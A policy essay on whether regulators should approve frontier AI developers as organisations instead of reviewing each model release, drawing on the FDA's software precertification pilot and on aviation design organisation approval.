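# Approving the developer instead of each release: lessons from medical software and aviation for frontier AI

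## What it means to approve a developer instead of a release

Organization approval is a regulator's decision that a company is competent to do certain work, not that one of its products is safe. It usually comes with privileges, which are actions the company may take without asking the regulator each time, such as approving a small change to a product already in use. Aviation regulators have long worked this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored a version for medical software between 2017 and 2022, and policy researchers have since discussed licensing or certifying frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

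Approving the developer is attractive mainly because it reduces the regulator's workload. When a regulator reviews every release, each review takes roughly the same effort, because someone has to read the documentation, run tests, question the engineers and write up a decision. The total work therefore grows with the number of releases, and software companies can release very often.

### The workload problem

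Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its Claude apps list eleven model launches between February 5 and October 7, 2026, an average of one every 24 days. Four fell between September 1 and October 7, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 launched six days apart. The technology site 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and at one point released two models two days apart.

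It is unclear what should count as a release. OpenAI's run includes small versions and one with restricted access, which may or may not need separate reviews. A product can also change substantially without a new model. In March 2026, without launching a new model, Anthropic let subscribers on two of its plans give Claude control of their computers so that it could open files and run developer tools.

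The pace of new models affects how long a review can usefully take, as well as how many reviews are needed. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, showing that most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who probably switch models faster than most people. Still, a two-month review would end at about the time these users were ready to switch to another model.

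Approving developers instead of each release could reduce a regulator's workload. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator oversees five developers, each with 12 releases a year, and that reviewing a release takes one team eight weeks. Reviewing every release takes 5 × 12 × 8 = 480 team-weeks a year. If the regulator instead appraises each developer once a year, at 20 team-weeks each, and reviews only one release in six, the appraisals take 5 × 20 = 100 team-weeks and the ten reviews take 10 × 8 = 80, for a total of 180. If a team works 48 weeks a year, the regulator needs ten teams under the first approach and four under the second.

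Twelve releases a year is a little below Anthropic's recent pace. The other inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to some of them. Each extra release adds eight team-weeks under full review and an average of one and a third under the alternative, so the saving grows as developers release more often. At 24 releases each, full review takes 960 team-weeks and the alternative takes 260. At three releases each, both take 120, and below that the appraisals take more time than they save. The share of releases that still need review matters just as much. At twelve releases each, the second regulator would need 340 team-weeks if half the releases needed review. If all of them did, it would need 580, which is more than full review would take.

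The saving arises because 50 of the 60 releases reach the public before the regulator has looked at them. Whether it is justified depends on how well the regulator chooses the ten it examines before release, and on how much it can learn about the other 50 by appraising the company.

This difference would matter to a real agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body for frontier models, had completed more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The imaginary regulator above would face 60 reviews in its first year. The comparison is loose, because an evaluation of national security risks may take more or less work than a review that ends in an approval.

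### What a regulator can examine

A regulator can examine a product, the process that produced it, or the organization that runs the process. Product evidence comes from the product itself and includes test results, trials and performance in the field. To assess the process, the regulator asks how the company tests changes, records defects and decides that something is ready to ship. To assess the organization, the regulator asks whether the company has the staff, money and internal lines of authority to keep following that process, even when a deadline is close. Process evidence is what the regulator learns about the process or the organization.

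Product evidence is direct, but it concerns one version and can become outdated when the product changes. Process evidence carries over from one version to the next, although it is indirect. It can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a developer's safety systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this example, among others, to argue for rules aimed at companies.

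Approval of an organization can be understood only by comparison with product review, which is the starting point in both medicine and aviation. In the United States, the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. Before a maker may sell a device, the device goes through premarket review, in which the maker submits evidence and the agency decides whether it gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The requirements depend on the device's class. Class I devices need only general controls, class II devices need special controls written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that Congress set up these classes in 1976 and that they fit poorly with software that makers keep updating after sale. The pilot explored whether an appraisal of the company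 could replace part of premarket review.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and, in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify aircraft designs. Their central document is the type certificate, a formal finding that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the airworthiness rules. Because the certificate covers the design, the maker does not have to prove the design again for each aircraft it builds, but someone has to approve any change to the design. An update to an AI model is more like a changed design than another aircraft built to the same design, since the new version may behave differently for everyone who uses it.

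### The four working parts

Every scheme for approving organizations needs an entry appraisal, in which the regulator examines the company's procedures, staff and records, and usually some of its past work. The resulting approval covers only certain kinds of work, because a company that has shown it can design cabin interiors may not be able to design wings. Similarly, an AI developer with a good record on chatbots might have little experience with agents that act on their own for days. The most developed example of such a scheme is EASA's design organisation approval (DOA), the European approval for companies that design aircraft or parts.

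The approval must then state the company's privileges and a rule for deciding which changes the company may approve and which must go to the regulator. Aviation classes a change as major if it appreciably affects airworthiness and minor if it doesn't. The rule is important because the company is normally the first to apply it, and a serious change it labels minor may never reach the regulator. AI has no settled equivalent, and model size would be a poor guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics when it came out in 2024.

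Once the company makes decisions that used to belong to the regulator, it also needs internal checks. Someone other than the people who built the change has to confirm that it meets the requirements, sign for it and leave a record that an outsider can follow. But the checker and the builder have the same employer. Toner and Fist, summarizing an early series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, raised this concern about developers who assess their own models, "grading their own homework". They proposed more expertise inside government and a stronger field of outside auditors.

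The last part is surveillance, the regulator's continuing checks after approval. The regulator can audit the company, reopen a sample of its past decisions, and follow incident reports and field performance. It also needs the power to narrow the privileges or withdraw the approval, because otherwise the approval is only a one-time test. Surveillance also depends on the regulator's independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American testing center (named in the article as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) were reporting informally to the White House, and that this had raised concerns about their independence.

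Suppose an approved AI developer prepares an update that makes its model faster. Its engineers classify the change as minor. A reviewer from a separate team checks the classification and test results and signs off, and the update goes out that afternoon. Four months later, the regulator examines the files for twenty such updates and finds that this one also made the model noticeably better at finding security flaws, which the classification rule treats as a major change. The regulator can now demand a full review of the model, require better tests for side effects, or withdraw the developer's privilege for changes of that kind. But people have already been using the update for four months, so surveillance can correct the developer's future decisions more reliably than it can undo the effects of this one.

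### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

People use "licensing", "certification" and "approval" loosely for several quite different arrangements. These differ most in whether and how each release is still reviewed.

| Arrangement | What it settles | Effect on the review of a release |
|---|---|---|
| License to operate | Who may carry on an activity at all | None by itself |
| Voluntary certification | Whether a company meets a published standard | None by itself |
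| Approval with privileges | Whether a company is competent, and what it may decide alone | Removes the regulator's prior review for the changes that the privileges cover |
| Delegation of the regulator's tasks | Which company staff may make findings on the regulator's behalf | The review takes place, but company staff do part of it |
| Law that applies above a certain size | Which companies carry certain duties | None by itself |

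Only an approval with privileges lets a developer skip a release review that the law would otherwise require. Developers under a license, a certificate or a size-based law can also release without review, but only where no law required one.

A license to operate makes an activity illegal for anyone who lacks one. A licensed company may still have to submit every product for approval, as drug makers do. Registration requires less than a license, because a developer only has to tell the government what it is building. Toner and Fist considered a registry of large models feasible at the time, but thought licenses to train such models would be hard to implement, partly because agencies lacked the capacity and partly because methods for managing the risks were still immature.

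Voluntary certification has no such force, because a company that fails or never applies can keep selling. The certificate may still matter to customers and insurers, and a legislature could later attach privileges to it, which would make it more than voluntary certification.

Delegation is the arrangement closest to an approval with privileges, since a company employee signs the paper in both cases. But a company using a privilege makes its own decision and is responsible for the result, whereas under delegation the employee makes a finding on the regulator's behalf and the regulator remains responsible for it. For example, under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit inside the company carries out certification tasks for the agency. A release can therefore be described as "reviewed" even if no government employee has studied the details.

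A law can cover a developer because of its size without anyone judging its competence. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could attach almost any duty to that threshold, from publishing a safety plan to submitting each model for review. They could also use it to decide which companies must seek an organization approval.

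The United States currently has little mandatory review of AI models that a privilege could waive. President Trump's 2026 executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, with no authority for the government to approve or block a launch. The 30-day window is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches this year, so reviews of one company's models could overlap. The administration finalized the testing framework in August but had not made it public by September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Lawmakers would have to create a review requirement before an American regulator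 could offer frontier developers aviation-style privileges that relax it.

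## How the FDA planned to precertify software companies

The FDA's plan started from the fact that software changes more often than hardware. Hardware makers modify their devices every few months to years, while software developers modify their products every few weeks to months, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the fullest version of the plan. *Advancing digital health* notes that the 1976 device classes also date from a time when medical technology was largely analog.

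Reviewing each software change can harm patients by delaying repairs. If an app miscalculates a dose and its developer fixes the error in an afternoon, patients keep using the faulty version while the developer waits for permission to release the fix. The FDA also doubted that it could learn enough about safety from studying the code, partly because software often affects patients indirectly. But software can record how people use it and where it fails. The FDA therefore wanted to gather more of its evidence after release and to rely more on the company before release.

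The FDA launched its pilot on July 27, 2017. More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the agency chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They included small startups and some of the world's largest companies, and some were software developers rather than traditional device makers. All nine agreed to accept site visits, describe their quality management systems and show the FDA the measures they used to develop, test and maintain software.

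With their help and public comments, the FDA wrote a Working Model, publishing two drafts in 2018 and version 1.0 in January 2019. It covered only software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. An app that looks for disease in a photograph would qualify, but the software that controls an insulin pump would not. Joining would be voluntary, and a company's products would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as before.

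The Working Model was a proposal with four components: an appraisal of the company, a decision about how much review each product needed, a shortened review for some products, and monitoring after release. The FDA did not intend to precertify any companies during its 2019 tests, and it ended the pilot in 2022 without adopting the program.

### Appraising the company

A company would first decide what the appraisal would cover. Large companies can vary a lot internally, so a company could limit the appraisal to a single business unit.

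The excellence appraisal would judge the unit against five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility, and proactive culture. Clinical responsibility means properly evaluating the software in clinical terms and addressing issues such as labeling and ease of use. Cybersecurity responsibility includes working with outsiders to find and fix weaknesses. A company with a proactive culture looks for problems and learns from them before anyone forces it to.

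These principles are too broad to check directly, so the FDA listed 12 organizational elements to examine (the Working Model calls them domains). Four concern the company as a whole:

- leadership and organizational support
- transparency
- people
- infrastructure and work environment

Another four cover work that continues throughout a product's life:

- risk management, with a focus on patient safety
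- configuration management and change control, which means keeping track of versions and of who may alter them
- measurement, analysis and continuous improvement of processes and products
- management of outsourced processes, activities and products

The rest follow the software from first idea to daily use:

- requirements management
- design and development
- verification and validation, which means checking that the software meets its requirements and works for its intended use
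- deployment and maintenance

For each element, the company would describe what it does, how it measures the results, and its targets and trends. It could offer certificates under existing quality standards as part of the evidence. The appraisers might then visit for two to five days, interview clinical and technical staff, and look at a sample of products to see how the company had applied its procedures. The FDA did not want the appraisal to be a compliance audit.

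The company would also choose its own performance measures. In one of the FDA's examples, a company judges its change control by counting old bugs that return after an update. This is a sensible measure of a process, because a count that doesn't fall may mean something is wrong with how the company releases software. In another example, a company checks whether it learns from real-world data by tracking how fast it brings changes to market and how positively users react to new features. It also looks at critical defects and complaints, but the first two measures could both improve even if the app were medically wrong. Letting companies choose their measures makes the appraisal workable for a startup as well as for Roche, but makes their results harder to compare.

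The FDA would carry out the appraisals during the 2019 tests. Later, it hoped to accredit outside appraisers and use their findings in its own decisions. A successful company would receive a precertification level and a set of measures to keep reporting, perhaps quarterly. Precertification would not be permanent, and a company might need another appraisal after a merger, a major restructuring, a move into a new area of medicine or a recurring safety problem. FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA’s Software Pre-Certification Program* (2019) pointed out that the FDA had not explained how bad findings in an ordinary quality inspection would affect a company's precertification.

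### Two levels, and a way in for newcomers

Both levels required a company to demonstrate excellence in all five principles. Level 2 also required a proven record of developing, delivering and maintaining products. Level 1 was open to companies with little or no record if their organization and plans suggested they could produce good lower-risk software.

The FDA's first draft, of April 2018, proposed to judge companies on their success in marketing and maintaining medical devices. The June draft, *Developing a Software Precertification Program* (2018), opened the program to companies of any size with no medical device on the market. Agata Anthony of GE Healthcare objected that giving such companies broad leeway "introduces unnecessary risk to the program", according to RAPS (2018), a society of regulatory affairs professionals.

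The FDA's compromise was to admit companies new to medical products but review more of what they made. Excluding newcomers would have favored established device makers, and some of the companies the FDA most wanted to attract came from consumer technology. Still, it's fair to object that a newcomer's appraisal has to rest largely on procedures that have never produced a medical product.

### Deciding how much review a product needs

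In the second component, called review pathway determination, the company would send the FDA a structured description of its product when it was ready to market the product or submit it for review. The description would cover what the software does, how well it performs, and which patients and conditions it is for. The company would propose a risk category, and FDA staff would confirm it and check that the information was complete. The FDA would then either let the company go ahead without premarket review or require a streamlined review. The agency would therefore see at least a short description of each new product, including those it did not review, and it intended to post these descriptions online.

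The FDA took its risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. They depend on two questions.

One factor is how bad the patient's condition is. A critical condition is life-threatening or requires major treatment, and the timing of treatment may matter. A serious condition progresses moderately, is often curable and does not normally need urgent intervention. A non-serious condition develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

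The other is how much the software's output matters to the patient's care. Software may treat or diagnose a condition. It may "drive" clinical management, for example by picking out early signs of disease or helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. Or it may only inform that management, by listing options or gathering relevant information in one place.

The answers form nine combinations, which the regulators sort into four types, of which Type IV is the riskiest. The FDA then also considered the company's level and whether the product was new or changed.

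| What the software does | New product | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses a critical condition (Type IV) | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | No review |
| Drives care for a critical condition, or treats or diagnoses a serious one (Type III) | Streamlined review | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review |
| Drives care for a serious condition (Type II) | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review |
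| Treats or diagnoses a non-serious condition, or informs care for a critical one (Type II) | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
| Drives care for a non-serious condition, or informs care for a serious or non-serious one (Type I) | No review | No review | No review |

The table omits full review because it would apply only to companies outside the program, which would continue to use the ordinary premarket routes. For a Level 2 company, the FDA would review only new products of Types III and IV and major changes to Type IV products. A Level 1 company would face more reviews, but the table would not bar it from entering the market with the riskiest kind of software, with the same streamlined review as a Level 2 company.

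For low-risk devices, the program offered less than it might seem to, because the FDA already exempted some of them from premarket review. According to RAPS, Bradley Merrill Thompson, general counsel of CDS, a coalition concerned with clinical decision support software, argued that makers of very low-risk products would take on the program's burdens and get nothing in return.

Minor changes would need no review at either level, even for software that diagnoses a life-threatening disease. The distinction between minor and major changes therefore mattered a great deal, and the FDA had not yet defined it. For the 2019 tests, the agency planned to start from its existing guidance on when a software change needs a new submission.

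The risk categories also left room for judgment. *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification* (Alon, Stern and Torous, 2020) applied them to 120 leading health apps, 20 for each of six conditions. It put 95 apps in the non-serious group and 18, all for schizophrenia, in the critical group. Of the 20 depression apps, 15 were classed as non-serious and only five as serious. A company that wanted to avoid review would have had a reason to describe its app's purpose in the mildest terms, and the FDA would have had to catch this when it checked the app's category.

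Alon and colleagues classed 58 of the apps as Type I, or exempt. Of these, 41 percent collected health information such as step counts, compared with 15 percent of the apps that might need review. The categories are based on medical risk and largely leave out privacy risk. The sample shows how the sorting might work, but not how many products the program would have exempted, because some of the apps gave no health advice and the FDA may not have regulated them at all.

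### The streamlined review

If a product needed review, the company would submit evidence about that product. It would leave out most of the evidence about how it develops software, because the FDA would already have that from the appraisal. The submission would include clinical results, an explanation of the clinical algorithm, performance tests, analyses of possible hazards and security threats, and the instructions for users. The FDA would examine these more closely for riskier products. It was considering doing part of the review interactively, by watching a demonstration, sharing screens or looking through test logs.

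The FDA would still decide whether to authorize a product. If it refused, the agency and the company would work out what evidence was missing. Repeated refusals would lead the FDA to reconsider the company's precertification.

It was unclear how much time this would save. FDA Law Blog found the streamlined package not very different from an ordinary 510(k), the common route in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company could omit its description of the development environment and some low-level test reports, but in the experience of the blog's lawyers, those were a small part of a submission and seldom caused trouble. Questions about performance data caused more of the delay, and the FDA would still ask them. If the lawyers were right, most of the program's benefit to companies would have come from the "no review" entries in the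 table, where the FDA would be relying most heavily on its appraisal of the company.

### Monitoring after release

Before launching a product, the company would agree with the FDA on what data to collect and how often. The data would cover patients' health and safety, users' experience, and the software's reliability and security. The company would collect and analyze the data itself, then send the agency trends and summaries instead of raw data. It would still have to report injuries and malfunctions under existing rules.

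Good results would help the company keep its precertification and might lengthen the time between appraisals. Bad ones could lead to a software fix or a new appraisal. The data could also support a wider claim about what the product does.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that looks for disease in medical images. It records each case in which it reports disease and the radiologist disagrees. When these false alarms become more common, the company investigates, finds a defect and issues an update. This kind of monitoring could catch an error that premarket tests had missed, but it would not reveal a tumor that both the program and the radiologist had overlooked, because finding one would require following the patients.

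FDA Law Blog also asked what would happen if the company and the FDA disagreed about the data. The FDA would often see the data only after the company had analyzed it and decided what to do.

### One app and one update

Suppose a company known for photo-editing software builds an app that checks pictures of skin rashes for early signs of Lyme disease and advises some users to see a doctor. The company has never sold a medical product. It passes the appraisal and receives Level 1.

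Lyme disease is often curable and seldom needs urgent treatment, so the company classes it as serious. Picking out early signs counts as driving clinical management, which makes the app Type II. The FDA confirms the category and, because the company is at Level 1, does a streamlined review of how often the app misses infected rashes and what happens to users who are falsely reassured. It then authorizes the app, and the company starts sending quarterly summaries.

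Two years later, the engineers retrain the app's image model to work better on darker skin. The company can release the update without review if it classes the change as minor or has reached Level 2. The FDA reviews the update only if the company classes the change as major and is still at Level 1. Suppose the retraining has made the app slightly worse at recognizing rashes on lighter skin. The first sign might be a shift in the monitoring data, which could be small because people the app has wrongly reassured may never report back.

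If the company then wanted the app to tell users outright whether they have Lyme disease, the new version would be Type III, because it would diagnose a serious condition. A Level 2 company needs a streamlined review for a new Type III product but not for a major change to an existing one. The FDA's involvement would therefore depend on whether the new version counted as a new product or a major change, which can't be determined from the table alone.

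### The premises behind the plan

In Appendix A of its 2022 final report, the FDA listed three premises that had guided its work on the appraisal. The pilot was meant to test these assumptions.

1. If a company consistently and rigorously applies appropriate processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software, the result will be high-quality, safe and effective medical software.
2. Some of the information that companies submit for each device describes practices they use across the organization.
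3. Making sure that companies keep applying and improving those practices can be more effective and efficient than reviewing the same information again for every device.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. If a company tests all its software in the same way, the FDA gains little by reading the same description in every submission. The second and third premises together could justify a streamlined review, in which the agency stops asking for repeated information but still examines each product.

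The "no review" entries also depend on the first premise. When a Level 2 company releases a new Type II app, the FDA has no clinical results for that app to check beforehand, so it has to infer from the company's habits that the app is probably safe. Whether good processes reliably lead to safe products is a much harder question, and the answer may be different for fixing bugs than for making sound medical judgments.

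The planned tests suited the later premises better than the first. The FDA would compare reviews based on the new, smaller package with traditional reviews of the same products. This could show whether reviewers reached the same decisions with less paperwork. The agency would consider the model confirmed once the framework stopped changing over multiple submissions. FDA Law Blog criticized this criterion because the agency neither justified it nor said how many submissions it would take. Testing the first premise would require following products from well-run and badly run companies and seeing which ones harmed patients. But the pilot had only nine companies, which the FDA had chosen partly for their record of quality.

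## What the FDA pilot found and why it ended

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022, mainly because, it said, it could not run the program it had designed without new powers from Congress. But it had also found that appraising a company could not replace some of its checks on individual products, a problem that a new law would not have solved.

### How the tests worked

In its January 2019 test plan, the FDA set out to test whether an excellence appraisal and a streamlined review would together give it as good a basis for judging a product as ordinary review did. It planned to try this on both old and new products.

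The retrospective tests used products the FDA had already reviewed. Staff would take a complete old submission and pull out only the parts a streamlined package would contain. Reviewers would read those parts and list what else they needed to reach a decision. The FDA would then check whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied the missing information, and adjust the appraisal accordingly.

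The prospective tests used new products. The FDA would appraise the company, which would then prepare an ordinary submission with everything the law required. FDA staff would assemble a mock streamlined package from the appraisal and the submission, and mask the rest. A separate team would try to reach a decision from the package alone. If the team found a gap, it could ask to see particular masked documents, and the FDA could learn from those requests what the appraisal had failed to cover.

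Some of these products would use the 510(k) route, but the pilot relied mainly on another, called De Novo. A new type of device automatically falls into class III, even if its risks are modest. Under De Novo, the maker asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, its order creates a new device type and, for class II, sets special controls for that type. Makers of similar devices can then use the 510(k) route. De Novo suited the pilot because, as the FDA explained in its legal plan, the special controls could include parts of the excellence appraisal or requirements to collect data after release.

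Every product in the tests still went through normal review, and the FDA based its official decision on the full submission, which protected patients from a mistake in the new method. The tests did not cover the boldest part of the plan, in which a precertified company would release some products without review. The FDA hoped only that good results would help it design that part later.

The test plan also stated that by the end the FDA "will have demonstrated" that the new process met the legal requirements, and it described no result that would count against the model.

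### What reviewers needed to know about a company

The first results were encouraging. By May 2019 the FDA had finished the retrospective tests, and reviewers generally reported that they could reach a decision from an appraisal summary and a streamlined package. But the summary was a mock-up that staff had written using visits to the pilot companies and public comments. The test could therefore show that reviewers were willing to rely on a good account of a company, but not whether they would have been right to do so.

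By 2022 the FDA was more cautious. It concluded that an appraisal summary was useful only as a short statement that the company was precertified, with no expectation that reviewers would revisit the appraisal, or as a detailed report for reviewers to study in depth alongside the product. Summaries in between left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially reviewers who had never seen an appraisal first-hand.

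This makes sense, because half a page about a company's testing practices gives a reviewer enough to have doubts but not enough to settle them. The two useful forms also have drawbacks. With a bare statement, any mistake in the appraisal carries over to every product the company submits. A detailed report avoids this, but Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that writing one might be as much work as preparing the software documents it was meant to replace.

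*Developing the Software Precertification Program* (FDA, 2020) reports that in mock reviews of masked submissions, the appraisals gave reviewers useful context, but the masked information reviewers needed to match the result of an ordinary review varied. Documents connecting a product's clinical evidence to its intended use were essential.

Some of that variation may have come from the reviewers rather than the products. In its final report, the FDA also noted that its staff varied in how they used the information in submissions, which Lenz said industry had complained about for years. If two reviewers can want different evidence for the same product, ordinary review is an unreliable standard for testing other methods. The FDA eventually decided that basing the tests on De Novo submissions had not been the best method.

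### What the appraisals measured

The appraisals took three to four business days instead of the five the FDA had expected. Each FDA team included at least a software expert, a clinical expert, and specialists in premarket review, compliance and business operations. Partly because of the pandemic, the agency then tried remote appraisals, with companies sending evidence in advance. It found this workable, although the in-person appraisals went into considerably more depth.

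A more serious problem was that the FDA deliberately started without fixed criteria, because it wanted to see how companies worked before deciding what to require of them. That was a reasonable way to begin, but it produced findings that were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that a permanent program would need to define in advance what it was appraising and use specially trained teams whose results were standardized and repeatable.

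The agency also gathered about 250 performance indicators from the appraisals, site visits, a public workshop, written comments and published research. Many overlapped, because companies used different names and formulas for similar things. The FDA sorted the common ones into nine categories:

- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and user adherence
- regression testing, which means retesting software after a change to make sure that nothing else has broken
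- releases
- rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and returns to an earlier version
- services, such as how much of the time the product is working
- security

The FDA found that it learned more from measured results of this kind than from a company's written procedures alone. A company can have an excellent procedure for regression testing and skip it when a deadline is close, so two years of test records are better evidence that it runs the tests. The FDA also found that companies used their measurements differently. Some could show that they had followed their documented processes, while the more mature ones could point to specific occasions when a measurement had led them to improve a process or make a device safer.

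Still, some of the formulas would be poor guides for a regulator. One company measure divided critical defects by all reported defects. If a product has 10 critical defects among 100, the rate is 10 percent. Recording another 100 trivial defects would lower the rate to 5 percent without making the product any safer. Another measure, called the deployment failure rate, counted failed deployments over 30 days, so a company with two failures in 60 deployments would look worse than a company with one failure in two. The FDA offered these as examples of what companies track, not as standards, but they show that the agency still had much work to do before it could compare companies.

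In 2020 the FDA also reported that the indicators commonly measured user experience, product performance and the handling of safety risks, but that measures of health benefits were harder to find.

### The limits of a company appraisal

The most important findings in the FDA's final report on the pilot were that appraisals of organizations would not be sufficient to replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices", and that the FDA needed to do more work before it could identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough without any premarket review. The agency added that device-specific reviews were particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices.

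The first part could mean that an appraisal can't replace these reviews for any moderate-risk device, or only that it can't replace them for every one. If the second meaning is right, an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices, but the FDA did not say which.

The FDA's explanation was that medical software varies too much. Products deal with different conditions and use different technologies, and how to test each one clinically or secure it depends on those details. This is unsurprising for clinical performance, since a company that has built a reliable heart monitor may know very little about how depression appears in teenagers. A product's security weaknesses also depend on what it connects to and what data it stores, and a careful company can overlook something in an unfamiliar design. This is less obvious, because cybersecurity responsibility was one of the five principles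 in the appraisal and seems to be largely a matter of good habits.

The Working Model would have let an established company launch, without premarket review, a new app that detects early signs of a serious disease. The pilot gave the FDA no basis for allowing this. The agency was also not yet ready to say which of the lowest-risk products could skip review based on an appraisal. It noted that, for certain devices, existing law already relies on quality systems and general rules instead of individual review, and suggested that a future program could build on this.

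Other parts of the plan were more promising. The FDA found that it could consider a company's software development practices once and apply what it learned to several products. It thought a future program could appraise the makers of devices at every level of risk, conduct fewer individual reviews, and focus the remaining ones on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other things an appraisal can't reveal. The pilot therefore supported shortening reviews more than skipping them.

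This does not mean that well-run companies were making unsafe software. The FDA observed that the companies in the pilot relied on measures associated with high-quality products, but it had no badly run companies to compare them with.

### How the law restricted the pilot

The pilot was small partly because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it imposes identical reporting requirements on ten or more people or companies. With nine participants, the FDA stayed below that number.

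The second restriction was the choice of De Novo. The FDA could formally apply its new approach only to low- to moderate-risk devices of a new type, so a company whose next product resembled something already on the market did not qualify. The FDA found few suitable devices among the nine participating companies.

Even a suitable device created a problem, because special controls apply to every device of a given type, whoever makes it. If the FDA had authorized a participant's new app on condition that the company report its rollbacks and defects every quarter, a competitor with a substantially equivalent app would have had to meet the same condition, even if it had never joined the pilot. The FDA had described this effect in its 2019 legal plan, which said that makers without an appraisal would have to meet all the applicable special controls through an ordinary 510(k).

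Finally, the FDA could not require participants to provide information beyond what the law already required. The companies volunteered a good deal, but the agency had trouble combining what they provided into methods it could apply consistently. The FDA could neither test its approach on a broad range of devices nor limit the legal effects of a narrow test to the companies taking part.

### The senators' objections

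Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, questioned the program early on, first writing to the FDA in October 2018. The agency replied in June 2019 and, according to MedTech Dive, argued that its efforts to set up precertification were critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field.

The FDA's reply did not satisfy the senators. On October 30, 2019, they published it along with a second letter, which asked 18 detailed questions and requested answers by November 20. They accepted that digital health devices could be valuable. *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2019) describes two remaining concerns: whether the planned system could adequately protect the public, and whether current law gave the FDA the authority to conduct even the pilot. The senators also asked about the excellence appraisals,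 the use of De Novo as the pilot's legal basis, and whether real-world data would be good enough for monitoring software after release.

The speed of change in digital health gives the FDA good reason to look for a different approach, but it doesn't make any particular approach safe or lawful. Congress could settle the senators' legal concern by passing a law, but not their other concern.

The FDA's final report supported much of what critics had said about the program. The agency agreed that it could not implement its plan under existing law, and it found that appraisals could not serve every purpose the plan had assigned them. The objection to the pilot itself looks weaker, because the FDA made every official decision through the usual routes, so no company received a marketing authorization because it had passed an appraisal.

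### Whether a new law would have been enough

In explaining why the pilot ended, the FDA first cited the limits of its legal authority, calling the Working Model "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities." It said a new approach would require legislation, which could supplement the existing routes instead of replacing them. As Lenz noted, the agency gave little detail about what that legislation should contain.

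Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer who had earlier argued that the program offered little to makers of very low-risk products, felt vindicated. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quoted him as saying that the program had flaws and that it was encouraging to see the FDA accept that it needed Congress. He thought the agency had wasted years on a program it should have known it lacked the authority to run, and he blamed the device industry for encouraging it.

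But Thompson did not want Congress simply to give the FDA what it asked for, because he feared the agency wanted "unbridled power". He thought the FDA could meanwhile do a lot under existing law by agreeing with a maker in advance on how an AI product may change, which is the idea behind predetermined change control plans.

The FDA had already stated in its January 2019 test plan that letting precertified companies take lower-risk products directly to market would need additional legislation, so this need was not a finding of the pilot. The pilot could have provided evidence that Congress should pass such legislation.

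Lenz thought the FDA might instead have confirmed that class II devices need premarket review even when a company has passed an appraisal more demanding than the usual manufacturing standards.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the law caused some of the gaps in the evidence. With more authority, the FDA could have enrolled 50 companies and required them all to report the same measures. Other gaps had nothing to do with the law. The FDA chose to begin without set criteria, it had trouble finding measures of health benefits, and its main tests compared regulatory decisions rather than patient outcomes. Even if Congress had allowed the agency to skip clinical reviews, the agency would still have needed evidence of when that was safe.

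The missing law seems a fair explanation for why the FDA did not go ahead with streamlined reviews. Reviewers could often use information about the company, and a larger program with uniform data might have solved many of the practical difficulties. The missing law is a poor explanation for the failure of the "no review" part, because the agency also lacked the evidence for it. Lenz's reading may go slightly too far, however, since the FDA had not found a reliable way to identify products that could safely skip review but had not established that there were none.

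### Where the FDA stands in 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA returned to the question of how to judge fast-changing software when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices are harder to test than most of the software in the pilot. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), reviewers usually rely on tests across a representative sample of a product's inputs and outputs, but a generative system may have too many of both for this to be practical.

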